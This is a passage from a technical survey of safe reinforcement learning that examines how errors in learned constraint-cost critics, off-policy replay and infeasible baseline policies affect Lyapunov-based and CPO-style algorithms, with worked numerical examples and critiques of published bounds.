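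One recent theorem does bound the error of a neural critic in every state. In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse a two-layer ReLU network that takes a single gradient step per target copy, so the critic never fully fits its targets. The theorem applies to an artificial family of problems in which the agent explores with uniformly random actions and learns the value of the best policy instead of a fixed one. The network width it requires for good performance grows with the sixth power of the number of observed variables. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ten variables and a thousand episodes per decision stage would require a hundred million hidden units.

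The bound also holds only up to an offset that is the same for all actions and may be as large as the returns. In a Lyapunov constraint, such an offset at the start state is a level error, so even a critic with this guarantee would need a separate estimate of the baseline's total cost.

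## What bias do replayed data and policy optimisation add?

The error bounds of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy apply when the baseline generated the training data. Safe DQN, safe DPI and possibly SDDPG instead train on a replay buffer, where most steps can come from older policies. Replay reduces the data needed because each step trains the critic many times, but it adds errors that on-policy data do not cause. The policy update adds another bias, even with fresh data, because it chooses actions partly by their estimated constraint costs.

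The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* divide off-policy learning into a problem about the future and a problem about the present. The first is that estimates of what happens after a recorded step must assume the baseline policy is followed, which the targets of Chow and colleagues already ensure. The second, harder problem is that states appear in the buffer as often as the older policies visited them, and the algorithms do not correct this.

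### Old proportions and missing actions

Suppose a critic assigns the same value to two corridors whose remaining constraint costs are 1 and 3, and the baseline uses both equally often. Trained on the baseline's own data, the critic learns 2, which is wrong for each corridor but gives the correct value at the start state. If the data come from older policies that took the lower-cost corridor 90 percent of the time, the critic learns 1.2, and the computed budget is 0.8 too large. The error is likely to be in this direction because older baselines tend to be more cautious.

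Replay can also help. A cautious baseline produces no data about a hazard it avoids, but the buffer may still contain some from an older, more exploratory policy.

The critic must also estimate the cost of actions that are missing from the data. When the buffer holds a step into state $x'$, the target needs $\hat Q_D(x',a')$ for the baseline's action $a'$, which earlier policies may never have taken in that state. If they haven't, the network extrapolates from other states and actions, and the target passes the result back to earlier states. New episodes under the baseline gradually supply the missing data, but they help much less with the per-state constraint, which needs the cost of actions that only the next policy will take.

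### When off-policy TD has the wrong solution

Off-policy data can also make temporal-difference learning unreliable, because the Bellman operator may no longer shrink errors. The classical error bounds then fail (*Emphatic TD Bellman Operator is a Contraction*, 2015), and training may diverge. Kolter (2011) proved in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* that the solution can be arbitrarily far from the true value even when the critic could represent that value well.

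His example has two states, and each step leads to either state with probability one half. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) reproduces it with a representation error of 0.01. The error of the TD solution grows without limit as the first state's share of the data approaches 0.71.

The same chain works with constraint costs. Let the cost be 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, with $\gamma=0.99$. The true constraint values are 49.5 and 50.5. The critic has a single weight $w$ and estimates the values as $w$ and $1.05w$, so with $w=48.8$ it would be within 1.5 percent of the truth in both states. If a share $p$ of the data comes from the first state, linear TD(0) settles where the average update is zero:

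$$p\,\big[0.99\cdot1.025\,w-w\big]+1.05\,(1-p)\,\big[1+0.99\cdot1.025\,w-1.05\,w\big]=0 .$$

| Share of data from the first state | Solution for $w$ (true value 49.5) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 31.5 |
| 50%, as under the baseline | 47.2 |
| 60% | 70.5 |
| 70% | 404 |
| 80% | −47.8, and training moves away from it |

Someone watching the training run could notice divergence, but at a share of 20 percent, training converges normally. If the first state is the start state, the computed budget is still 18 too large, even though the critic could have been accurate to within 1.5 percent.

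Several remedies exist for linear critics. Kolter found a condition on the data that restores an error bound, and his algorithm reweights the samples until they meet it. In the two-state example, the condition holds only when the first state supplies at most 51 percent of the data. *Proximal Gradient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) gives the resulting bound as $(1+\gamma\sqrt{\rho_{\max}})/(1-\gamma)$ times the best achievable error, where $\rho_{\max}$ measures the mismatch between the policies. At $\gamma=0.99$ this factor is at least 199, compared with 7.1 on-policy. Emphatic TD, which changes how much each sampled state counts, has an error bound for general pairs of policies.

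Another remedy is to use more observed steps in each target. *Analysis of Off-Policy $n$-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives a two-state example in which every refit of a one-step target multiplies the error by 1.19. With $n$ observed steps the factor is $1.2\times0.99^n$, which drops below 1 at $n=19$. The example has only one action, but nineteen consecutive steps in a replay buffer contain nineteen actions chosen by older policies. Correcting for those actions with probability ratios makes the targets very noisy.

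These examples are constructed and use linear critics, so they don't show how often a neural constraint critic fails this way. They do show that ample capacity and replayed data don't guarantee that a critic is nearly right.

### What the data must cover

The positive results depend on an assumption about coverage. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) proposed fitted Q-evaluation to check constraints from a fixed dataset. Each round fits a new estimate to targets computed from the previous estimate.

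To state the assumption, consider every state and action that some sequence of policies could reach $m$ steps after the start. Divide the probability of reaching it by its share of the data, and let $\beta(m)$ be the largest such ratio. The assumption is that the weighted average $\beta=(1-\gamma)^2\sum_{m\ge1} m\gamma^{m-1}\beta(m)$ is finite. With enough data, the error after $K$ rounds then satisfies, with high probability,

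$$|D_{\pi_B}(x_0)-\hat D(x_0)|\le\frac{\sqrt\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\left[\sqrt\beta\,(2b+e)+\frac{2\gamma^{K/2}D_{\max}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}\right].$$

Here $b$ is the critic's worst error in representing a target, and $e$ is a statistical error that shrinks with more data. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor in front is 995. Even with $b=0$, $e=0.001$ and $\beta=10$, the first part of the bound is 3.1. Bringing the last part below 0.1 takes about 2,400 rounds when $D_{\max}=1$, whereas the undiscounted grid-world experiments used about five target refreshes per baseline.

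Le and colleagues show that learning can fail without coverage, using a "combination lock", a chain of states that the agent can traverse only by choosing the right action every time. With two actions and twenty steps, an agent acting at random reaches the end of the chain about once in a million attempts. They also write that $\beta$ is finite for any finite decision problem, but this holds only if the data include every reachable state and action.

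Evaluating a single baseline should not require data on what every other policy might do. Hong, Li and Tewari's later guarantee, for instance, compares the data only with the visits of candidate policies. The theorem bounds the error in a policy's total cost (the level error), but a Lyapunov method also needs a bound on the action-difference error. Bounding that error in the same way would require starting the evaluation from the states and actions that the new policy will choose. If the buffer lacks one of those actions, the ratio of visits to data is infinite.

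Le and colleagues tested fitted Q-evaluation on favourable data. On an 8-by-8 grid with holes, they collected 5,000 trajectories from a shortest-path policy with added random actions. In a car-racing game, they collected about 94,000 steps from a randomised agent. The method estimated the constraint cost about as well as the best alternative on the grid, and clearly better than three established methods in the racing game. These results support using it to evaluate a known policy from varied data.

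### Selecting the underestimated actions

A critic whose errors average zero can still produce a biased policy. Suppose an action adds 1 to the constraint cost compared with the baseline, and the allowance is 0.5. The critic's estimate of this excess has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The action passes the constraint if the estimate is at least one standard deviation too low, which happens 16 percent of the time. If a state has ten such actions with independent errors, at least one passes 82 percent of the time ($1-0.841^{10}$).

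Suppose every state offers these ten actions and the task rewards them. In each state the agent takes an action that passes, or the baseline's action if none does. Its average excess is 0.82 per visit, so its total extra cost exceeds the budget by 64 percent. With one candidate per state, the average would be 0.16, well within the allowance of 0.5. With four it would be just under the allowance, and with five it would be over. A policy that can randomise would exceed the budget by more, because it could also take a failing action with reduced probability.

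Errors in a neural network are rarely independent. If all ten actions shared the same error, they would pass or fail together and the figure would again be 16 percent. The size of this effect therefore depends on how many distinct errors the optimiser can choose from, which is hard to know for a large or continuous action space.

New data correct underestimates of an action's constraint cost more readily than overestimates. When the agent takes an action whose cost was underestimated, it observes the cost and the critic can learn from it, but only after the harm has occurred. The policy avoids actions whose cost is overestimated, so nothing corrects those estimates. A replay buffer full of old steps slows the correction of underestimates, because new observations make up only a small part of each batch.

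### Is there a minimum in the target?

Several papers give a related explanation for underestimated constraint costs. If the critic's training target takes the smallest estimate among the next actions, as in Q-learning, zero-mean noise $\xi$ becomes a downward bias:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{a'}\big(Q_D(x',a')+\xi(a')\big)\big]\le\min_{a'}Q_D(x',a').$$

When ten actions have the same true cost and their estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 0.5, the lowest estimate is 0.77 too low on average. If every target had this bias, it could accumulate to about 76 at $\gamma=0.99$.

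The constraint critics of Chow and colleagues have no such minimum. Their target averages over the actions of a fixed baseline, so zero-mean errors that are independent of the baseline still average to zero. But the baseline was itself selected earlier. If the critic still makes the errors that led the optimiser to choose the baseline's actions, its estimates for those actions are too low on average, and so are the targets computed from them. Selection can therefore affect the level error too, although more weakly than a minimum in every target would.

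Gao and colleagues use the minimising target to motivate their study, then extend the argument to actor-critic methods. When a policy exceeds its limit, the update moves it towards actions with low estimated cost. They compare the updated policy $\hat\pi$ with the policy $\pi$ that the true costs would have produced. The estimated cost of $\hat\pi$ is at most that of $\pi$, while its true cost is at least that of $\pi$. If the estimate for $\pi$ is not too high on average, the estimate for $\hat\pi$ must be too low. The argument therefore assumes that the critic had no upward bias before the update.

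They measured the bias in two existing algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian. PID Lagrangian adjusts the weight on the constraint cost like an industrial controller. For various states, they subtracted the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy from the critic's estimate. The difference was consistently negative across the simulated environments they plotted, but they did not tabulate its size.

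This is good evidence that constraint critics underestimate in practice, but weaker evidence for the proposed cause, since both algorithms learn from fresh data and neither needs a minimum in its target. Rare costs, a critic that lags behind the policy, and selection by the policy update could all contribute, and the measurement does not separate their effects. With episodes of up to 1,000 steps, one such measurement can also take a million steps, a tenth of a full training run in their experiments.

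Their correction, MICE, keeps a memory of states in which the previous policy incurred a constraint cost. It compares the current state with its ten nearest neighbours in this memory and adds

$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{0.001}{l_i^2+0.001}}$$

to the cost in the training target, where $l_i$ is the distance to neighbour $i$ after a random projection. Before normalisation, the extra cost is 3.2 if all ten neighbours coincide with the current state, 0.95 if they are 0.1 away and 0.1 if they are 1 away. A weight on this term rises when the critic underestimates observed returns and falls when it overestimates them.

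Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using a cost limit of 25, ten million steps and six random seeds. The bias moved close to zero, violations became rarer, and task performance was similar to or better than that of the comparison methods. Taking the higher of two cost critics' estimates reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. Replacing the memory term with a constant gave worse results, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so the memory did more than make the agent generally cautious.

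The theory behind MICE is less persuasive. One theorem gives a bound equal to CPO's worst-case bound minus the expected total of the extra costs. Like CPO's bound, it assumes exact advantages, so it leaves out the estimation error that MICE is meant to correct. It also keeps CPO's penalty term, which is about $1400\,A_{\max}$ at the paper's settings ($\gamma=0.99$ and a KL limit of 0.01). With $A_{\max}=0.1$, the extra costs would have to total 140 to offset it. Another theorem proves that the critic converges, but only for a lookup table, with infinitely many visits to every state and action and an extra cost that vanishes. The update rule multiplies the extra cost's weight by $\gamma^n$ at update $n$. This factor is less than one percent by the 500th update, and as it vanishes, so does the improvement over CPO's bound.

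### Conservative critics

Other methods raise the estimates where the data are thin. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, do this with one critic that estimates the probability of a catastrophic failure. Besides fitting its targets, the critic learns to give higher values to the current policy's actions and lower values to the actions in the buffer. For a lookup table, the minimum of their training loss is

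$$\hat Q(x,a)=y(x,a)+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{buffer}}(a|x)}-1\right),$$

where $y$ is the usual target and $\alpha$ sets the strength. An action with probability 0.4 under the policy and 0.1 in the buffer gains $3\alpha$. With the probabilities reversed, it loses $0.75\alpha$.

This pattern would suit a Lyapunov constraint, where raising every estimate equally does not help. Suppose the buffer contains only data from the baseline $\pi_B$, and let $\pi$ be the proposed next policy. The added terms then average to zero under the baseline, so its estimated total does not change. In the per-state constraint they add $\alpha\sum_a(\pi-\pi_B)^2/\pi_B$, which is never negative and grows as $\pi$ moves away from $\pi_B$. Whether this margin is large enough still depends on the unknown error.

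In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method, the agent executes an action only if the critic's estimate of its failure probability is at most $(1-\gamma)(d_0-\hat D)$, where $\hat D$ comes from the failures observed in the previous round. This threshold has the same formula as the constant auxiliary cost, but they compare it with the action's whole failure probability instead of its excess over the baseline. With their limit of 0.03 and $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold is at most 0.0003. If 100 attempts produce no acceptable action, the agent takes the action with the lowest estimate.

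In five simulated robot tasks, the method cut failures by up to 50 percent compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task reward. Stricter limits slowed learning. Even with a limit of zero, the method failed quite a few times early on. The researchers attribute these failures to the critic's initial errors and concede that their theory doesn't account for them.

Their main theorem adds a sampling error to CPO's bound and subtracts $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the advantage. To guarantee the constraint limit, they require $\Delta$ to exceed $2\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ plus a term for the sampling error. With a KL limit of $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, $\Delta$ would have to exceed 28. But they cap the failure estimate at 1, so $\Delta$ cannot be more than 2, and the guarantee would need a KL limit roughly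 200 times smaller.

### Ensembles and their blind spots

An ensemble trains several critics and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Wu and colleagues use the mean estimate plus $k$ standard deviations. The earlier selection example shows the trade-off, if one assumes that the standard deviation of 0.5 is known and that only the new actions' estimates are raised:

| $k$ | At least one of ten unsafe actions passes | An action with a true excess of 0.2 passes |
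|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 73% |
| 1 | 21% | 34% |
| 2 | 1% | 8% |

Wu and colleagues' experiments show the same conflict. They first compared the critic of a standard off-policy Lagrangian method with the average cost of 100 test episodes, and found that the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy satisfied the constraint poorly. Raising $k$ generally lowered the cost, but too high a value held back the reward. With $k=0$, their algorithm never settled within the limit on two of the navigation tasks. The full algorithm also penalises violations more steeply, which keeps the policy near one solution and gives the critics data from that region. Wu and colleagues prove that updates stabilise near a local optimum if this penalty is strong enough, but they do not bound the violation.

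They also tested the algorithm on an advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, where the constraint was each advertiser's required return. In the fourth week it violated 17.3 percent of these constraints, which is far from reliable compliance but better than the 19.5 to 23.1 percent for four other methods. It also collected more than twice the payments of the best of those methods.

Disagreement among the critics reveals only the errors they do not share. All the critics in this ensemble learn from the same data and differ only in their initial weights. If the data contain no collisions, they can all assign zero cost to a dangerous shortcut. On a navigation task with rare costs, Wu and colleagues' raised estimate failed to overestimate early in training.

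Li, Kooij and Spaan found the same weakness in 2026 with more elaborate critics, each of which predicts a range of possible total costs. The algorithm pools these predictions and discards the lowest ones. On tasks where a speed violation gives an immediate signal, test costs quickly fell almost to zero. On navigation tasks with rare costs, discarding predictions could suppress learning, so there they kept them all and used a cautious upper estimate. The bias eventually approached zero, but early in training the critic underestimated costs and the agent exceeded its limit. Their rule for safe exploration assumes accurate critics, and they conclude that underestimation is the main bottleneck on such tasks, ahead of the exploration strategy.

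In their driving tests, a comparison method that explores optimistically had 97 collisions in 2,000 test episodes of an overtaking task and ran out of time in 887. Their algorithm had 99 collisions and no timeouts. At an intersection, their algorithm had 12 collisions, against 23 for the method of Wu and colleagues, but it caused more unsafe events while collecting training data (1,123 against 739). Each result comes from a single training run. The cost limit was 0.01 per episode and each collision added 10, so 12 collisions in 2,000 episodes give an undiscounted average cost of 0.06 per episode.

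An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot test its estimates. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) therefore trains the critic with a penalty meant to keep its average estimate for unsafe and unfamiliar actions above a chosen threshold. The penalty weight that guarantees this depends on the true constraint value and on how often each action appears in the data compared with the set being penalised. The true constraint value is unknown, so in practice the weight has to be tuned.

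## What happens when the baseline policy is infeasible?

If a critic underestimates constraint costs, the policy update can produce a policy that exceeds the limit. The iterative algorithms then use that policy as the next baseline. The first baseline can also be infeasible, since nothing in the initialisation of a policy network ensures that it satisfies the limit. Proposition 1 does not apply in either case, because it guarantees that a policy is feasible only if the previous one was.

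### A negative budget

If the critic detects the violation, $\hat D(x_0)$ is above $d_0$ and the computed budget is negative. The linear program for the auxiliary cost then has no solution, but the deep algorithms skip the program and calculate $\hat\epsilon$ from a formula. The published pseudo-code does not clip this formula at zero, so $\hat\epsilon$ becomes negative. The left-hand side of the per-state constraint is zero for an unchanged policy, so the baseline violates the constraint. The policy then has to become safer at every state, which may raise the task cost.

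With exact values, one such update can restore feasibility. Let $v=D_{\pi_B}(x_0)-d_0$ be the baseline's violation, and set $\epsilon=-(1-\gamma)v$ in every state. The Lyapunov function is then $L(x)=D_{\pi_B}(x)-v$, which equals $d_0$ at the start state. If the new policy $\pi_+$ satisfies the per-state constraint everywhere, then $T_{\pi_+,d}[L]\le L$, and applying the operator repeatedly gives

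$$D_{\pi_+}(x)\ \le\ D_{\pi_B}(x)-v\quad\text{for every state }x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D_{\pi_+}(x_0)\le d_0 .$$

In the ten-decision example, a baseline that takes the shortcut with probability 0.6 has a true cost of 3, which exceeds the limit of 2. The allowance is $-0.1$ per decision, so the new probability $p$ must satisfy $0.5\,(p-0.6)\le-0.1$. The robot therefore takes the shortcut with probability at most 0.4, which reduces its cost to 2 or less.

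### One state can block the update

When the constant is negative, the inequality requires the new policy to reduce the expected remaining cost by $v$ from every state, including states where little or no cost remains. If a robot has parked safely at its goal, for example, there is no remaining cost to reduce, so no policy can satisfy the inequality in that state.

In the undiscounted setting of 2018, the required reduction shrinks with the number of steps left, but the constraint still fails in any state where every action ends the episode. The constraint cost depends on the state, so no action taken there can lower it. (The ten-decision example avoids this problem because it attaches the cost to the action.)

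The junction example has such a state in the middle of the route, at the hazard. Suppose the baseline cuts through the hazard half the time. Its constraint value is 3.10, the limit is 2, and the constant auxiliary cost is $-0.11$. The robot has only one way out of the hazard, so the left-hand side of the constraint there is zero, which is more than $-0.11$. The update therefore has no solution, even though always taking the detour would give a constraint value of zero.

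One workaround is to enforce the constraint only where the robot has a choice of actions. At the junction, this lowers the probability of cutting through to 0.32 and the true cost to 2.25. Another round lowers the true cost to 2.05, and further rounds bring it closer to 2 without reaching it.

A better solution is to let the auxiliary cost vary by state. The baseline makes about 6.9 discounted visits to the junction, so an auxiliary cost of $-0.16$ there and zero at the hazard adds up to the whole deficit of 1.10. One update then lowers the probability to 0.278 and the cost to exactly 2. This method requires visit counts, which the deep algorithms do not estimate. Dropping the condition $\epsilon\ge0$ from the original linear program would not produce this solution. The objective would then have no maximum, because one could keep adding auxiliary cost in rarely visited states and subtracting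 a smaller amount in frequently visited ones.

The deep algorithms respond to a negative $\hat\epsilon$ in different ways. For safe DQN and safe DPI, Chow and colleagues describe a smoothed version of the problem in each state, whose solution has action probabilities proportional to $\exp\big(-(\hat Q+\lambda\hat Q_L)/\tau\big)$. The parameter $\tau$ controls the smoothing, and $\lambda\ge0$ is the weight that makes the policy meet the constraint. If no policy can meet it, the best $\lambda$ is infinite and the agent takes the action with the lowest $\hat Q_L$.

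Choosing the action with the lowest $\hat Q_L$ can favor longer episodes over safer ones when $\hat\epsilon$ is negative, because $\hat Q_L=\hat Q_D+\hat\epsilon\,\hat Q_T$. At $\hat\epsilon=-0.1$, prolonging the episode by ten steps lowers an action's $\hat Q_L$ by 1, which can outweigh a real difference in safety.

SPPO has only one inequality, averaged over states, and its closed-form step can satisfy that inequality whenever the averaged gradient is not zero. Averaging weakens the original guarantee, but when the baseline policy is infeasible, it prevents a single state from blocking recovery.

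The safety layer of SDDPG-a and SPPO-a can instead change the action too much. When the action barely affects the predicted cost, the linear approximation requires a very large change to achieve the required reduction. In the earlier driving example, the baseline drives at 1 metre per second. With a critic slope of 0.5, an allowance of $-0.2$ slows the robot to 0.6 metres per second. With a slope of 0.01, the same allowance gives a speed of $-19$ metres per second.

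### A violation the critic misses

If $\hat D(x_0)$ is below $d_0$ but the true value is above it, the baseline's infeasibility goes undetected in the update. The computed budget is positive, the baseline satisfies its own constraint, and the agent may increase its constraint cost further.

The 2018 learning experiments may have started from an infeasible baseline. Chow and colleagues used a randomised baseline to make the tasks harder. In the standard setting, obstacles covered 30 percent of the grid, so an agent wandering evenly over it would be on obstacles for about 30 of its 100 steps, well above the limits of 1 and 5.

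If the constraint network's outputs start near zero, the first update probably cannot detect such a violation. With about five target refreshes per baseline, $\hat D(x_0)$ then covers only about five steps, and the agent starts in a safe region. The estimated episode length is also about five steps, so a limit of 5 gives an allowance of about 1 per step, which equals the constraint cost of standing on an obstacle. The estimate needs about 1,000 episodes, or twenty baselines, to cover a full episode. The agents did eventually find safe policies, so recovery from a bad start is possible.

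### Recovery over several rounds

The ten-decision example shows how different critics affect the results when the baseline is infeasible. It starts with a shortcut probability of 0.6, and each policy becomes the next baseline. The table gives the true constraint costs, and the limit is 2.

| Critic | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct total, three quarters of the difference between actions | 3 | 1.67 | 2.11 | 1.96 |
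| Correct total, half the difference | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Correct total, twice the difference | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.13 |
| Half of every cost | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The alternation with half the difference comes from the update rule. Let $r$ be the ratio of the estimated difference between actions to the true one, and let $C_k$ be the true cost in round $k$. If the critic's total is correct and the robot uses its whole allowance,

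$$C_{k+1}-d_0=\Big(1-\frac1r\Big)\,(C_k-d_0).$$

At $r=1/2$ the factor is $-1$, so the policy alternates between violating the constraint and being too cautious by the same amount. These swings die out when $r>1/2$, but when $r<1/2$ they grow until no policy can meet the constraint. A partial update with mixing weight $\alpha$ changes the factor to $1-\alpha/r$, which prevents overshooting if $\alpha\le r$.

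Overestimating the difference in cost between actions makes the agent too cautious when the baseline is feasible, but not cautious enough when it is infeasible. The critic that doubles the difference predicts that a small change will bring the cost down to the limit, so the agent makes only half the necessary correction each time, and every policy in that row is still over the limit.

Deliberate pessimism can also obstruct recovery. The conservative critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues adds a margin that grows as the new policy moves away from the data, even if it moves towards safer actions. Suppose the robot's data come only from the baseline that takes the shortcut with probability 0.6. If the strength $\alpha$ of the margin is above 0.15, no policy satisfies the learned constraint, because the margin outweighs the reduction in cost.

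When the critic halves every cost, the true cost settles at 4, even if training starts from a worse baseline. If the robot always takes the shortcut, its true cost is 5 and the estimate is 2.5, which is above the limit of 2. The update then lowers the shortcut probability to 0.8, where the estimate is 2 and the true cost is 4.

### Where a feasible baseline could come from

One candidate for a feasible baseline is the policy with the lowest possible constraint cost. Chow and colleagues suggest it in a footnote and use it to start their planning experiments. If any feasible policy exists, this one is feasible. When the model is known, ordinary dynamic programming can find it by minimizing the constraint cost alone.

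Without a model, finding a feasible baseline policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The agent has to learn which actions are harmful, usually by taking some of them, before the safe learning method can start. If it uses Q-learning, the resulting policy may be good, since choosing the safest action only requires ranking the actions correctly. But the minimum in the training target is likely to make the estimate of the policy's total cost too low, and the first budget depends on that estimate.

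The other candidate is a hand-built controller, such as one that drives slowly and stops for obstacles. An engineer can measure its constraint cost before learning starts, but this takes many episodes when accidents are rare. Suppose a collision adds 500 to the constraint cost, can happen at most once per episode and is the only source of that cost. The engineer then needs about 750 episodes without a collision to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the expected cost is below 2. θ-projection also requires a policy network that imitates the controller, because the method expands the constraint around the baseline's parameters. The engineer would have to test this network too, since it may be less safe than the controller.

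### The safeguard update

The 2020 paper acknowledges that a bad step can make the policy infeasible and that the algorithm cannot automatically recover. Chow and colleagues therefore propose a safeguard. When the policy is infeasible, the algorithm ignores the task and moves the parameters downhill on the constraint cost:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha_{\mathrm{sg}}\,\nabla_\theta D_{\pi_\theta}(x_0)\Big|_{\theta=\theta_k}.$$

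A step size $\alpha_{\mathrm{sg}}$ much larger than the usual one makes recovery fast but can leave the agent too cautious. This update does not require an improvement in every state, so the hazard in the junction example would not block it, and the robot would cut through less often.

The formula uses the true constraint value, but the algorithm has only an estimate. If the same critic's estimate triggers the safeguard, the safeguard does not start for any violation that the critic fails to detect. With the critic that halves every cost, the safeguard starts only when the true cost exceeds 4. The estimated gradient still points in the right direction, because halving all costs changes only its length. Errors in comparing actions, however, can make the gradient point in the wrong direction.

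Sampled trajectories could replace the critic in both roles. The average constraint cost of $N$ trajectories $\xi_j$ can show whether the policy exceeds the limit, and the gradient has the estimate

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}D(\xi_j)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\xi_j),$$

where $D(\xi_j)$ is the total constraint cost of a trajectory and $P_\theta(\xi_j)$ its probability under the policy. Chow and colleagues use this estimator in their version of the Lagrangian method and warn that its variance can be high for long trajectories.

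It is hard to tell how much the safeguard contributed to the published results. For the simulated locomotion tasks, Chow and colleagues treated it as an on/off setting in a search over many configurations, and reported the best configuration for each algorithm without saying which ones used it. In the robot-navigation task, all the algorithms settled above the limit of 100, so the Lyapunov algorithms' baselines were infeasible late in training. Chow and colleagues blame approximation error and randomness, and suggest that the limit may have been too strict. A critic that underestimates every cost would produce the same pattern, but the paper does not report the critic's estimates.

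### Recovery in CPO

CPO has a similar recovery step with a fixed length. Let $q$ be the gradient of the estimated total constraint cost, with $H$ and the KL limit $\delta$ as before. To first order, the most that one update can reduce the constraint cost is

$$m=\sqrt{2\delta\,q^\top H^{-1}q}.$$

If the violation $v$ is at most $m$, the normal update still has a solution and can correct the violation while also improving the task where possible. Otherwise, Achiam and colleagues use the whole step to lower the constraint cost:

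$$\theta=\theta_B-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{q^\top H^{-1}q}}\;H^{-1}q .$$

A line search then shortens the step if necessary. Each step reduces the violation $v$ by the predicted amount $m$, so recovery takes about $v/m$ rounds. With a violation of 2 and $m=0.25$, that is eight rounds, and the agent still exceeds the limit in most of them. CPO estimates the violation from sampled trajectories, so a level error in the critic does not prevent recovery from starting. The direction $q$, however, depends on learned advantages.

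### Projection-based CPO

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, object that CPO's recovery can be slow. They also write that CPO's update becomes infeasible whenever the current policy violates the constraint, which overstates the problem, since small violations leave it solvable. Their own algorithm, PCPO, works in two steps. It first improves the task within the KL limit and ignores the constraint. If the result exceeds the limit according to the linearised constraint, the second step moves to the nearest parameters that satisfy it:

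$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_{k+\frac12}-\left[\frac{v+q^\top(\theta_{k+\frac12}-\theta_k)}{q^\top M^{-1}q}\right]_+M^{-1}q .$$

Here $v$ is the current policy's constraint value minus the limit, so it is negative when the policy is below the limit. The matrix $M$ is $H$ if the algorithm measures distance by KL divergence, and the identity matrix if it uses ordinary distance between parameters. The KL limit does not apply to the projection, so a solution exists whenever $q$ is not zero. *CSPO* (2026) describes the trade-off as a simpler update in exchange for enforcing feasibility only after the reward step.

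Because the projection has no length limit, PCPO can attempt in one round what takes CPO eight. The cost appears in its worst-case bound. For an infeasible baseline and KL projection, Yang and colleagues prove a result that, in terms of $m$, becomes

$$D_{\pi_+}(x_0)\ \le\ d_0+\sqrt{2\delta\Big(1+\frac{v^2}{m^2}\Big)}\;\frac{\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $v=0$, this is CPO's bound for a feasible start. The extra term $\delta v^2/m^2$ is the approximate KL distance from the baseline to the linearised constraint set. If $v=8m$, the permitted excess is about eight times that from a feasible baseline. At $\gamma=0.99$ and the step size $\delta=10^{-4}$ used in the experiments, the excess rises from $140\,A_{\max}$ to about $1130\,A_{\max}$.

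At these settings, the theorem does not even guarantee that the violation shrinks. To remove a violation $v$, the new policy needs an average advantage of $-(1-\gamma)v$ or lower, so $A_{\max}$ is at least $0.01\,v$. The permitted excess is therefore at least $1.4\,v$, more than the baseline's violation. The proof also assumes exact advantages and a convex constraint set, which the researchers concede may not hold for neural network policies.

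In practice PCPO did much better than this. Yang and colleagues tested it on two tasks with safety constraints and two traffic-control tasks with fairness constraints, running each five times. It was the only algorithm that learned policies satisfying the constraints in all four tasks. For the same reward, a simulated point robot trained with PCPO violated its constraints 66 times less than one trained with CPO when running in a circle, and 15 times less when gathering objects.

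Projection using Euclidean distance satisfied the constraints better than projection using KL divergence. A suspected cause is a poor estimate of $H$, which can point the KL projection in a bad direction. Such an error would affect the recovery step even with a perfect critic.

In the ten-decision example, a critic that estimated the total cost correctly but halved the difference between actions would still make PCPO's first correction too large, taking the true cost from 3 to 1. But the cost would not jump back to 3 in the next round, because the KL limit applies to the task step. The cost would return to its own limit gradually, and later overshoots would be small.

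### Updates that work from any policy

Another approach replaces the constraint with a penalty, so that any policy can be the starting point. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds $\sigma\max(0,s)$ to the task objective, where $s$ is the new policy's predicted excess over the limit. This penalty is exact, meaning that a large enough finite $\sigma$ gives the same solution as the constraint whenever the constrained problem has one.

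They prove that the violation never increases from one round to the next, whatever the initial policy. That is weaker than a guarantee of recovery, because a violation that stays constant also satisfies the theorem. The proof applies to a version with exact advantages and an additional penalty for changing the policy. Sun and colleagues drop this additional penalty in practice because it would make the steps very small, and limit the KL divergence instead. The remaining guarantee is

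$$D_{\pi_+}(x_0)\ \le\ d_0+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+s .$$

This bound includes any constraint violation that the limited step leaves uncorrected, whereas in PCPO's bound a large initial violation multiplies the worst-case term.

The researchers trained FCPO on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. In evaluation, its average cost met the limit in six tasks and CPO's in four. For one of the tasks that CPO failed, the paper lists identical figures for CPO and another algorithm, which suggests a copying error. FCPO exceeded the limit on the two tasks where a robot has to reach a goal among randomly placed hazards, with average costs of 29.8 and 31.4. CPO exceeded it by slightly less, with 26.5 and 30.3. The comparison does not separate recovery from the rest of training, so it doesn't show how quickly either algorithm returns to the limit after a violation.

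## What have experiments with these algorithms shown?

Most published experiments with the Lyapunov-based algorithms report curves for task performance and constraint cost. These curves show whether the policies stayed within the limit, but not how accurate the critic was.

### The grid world

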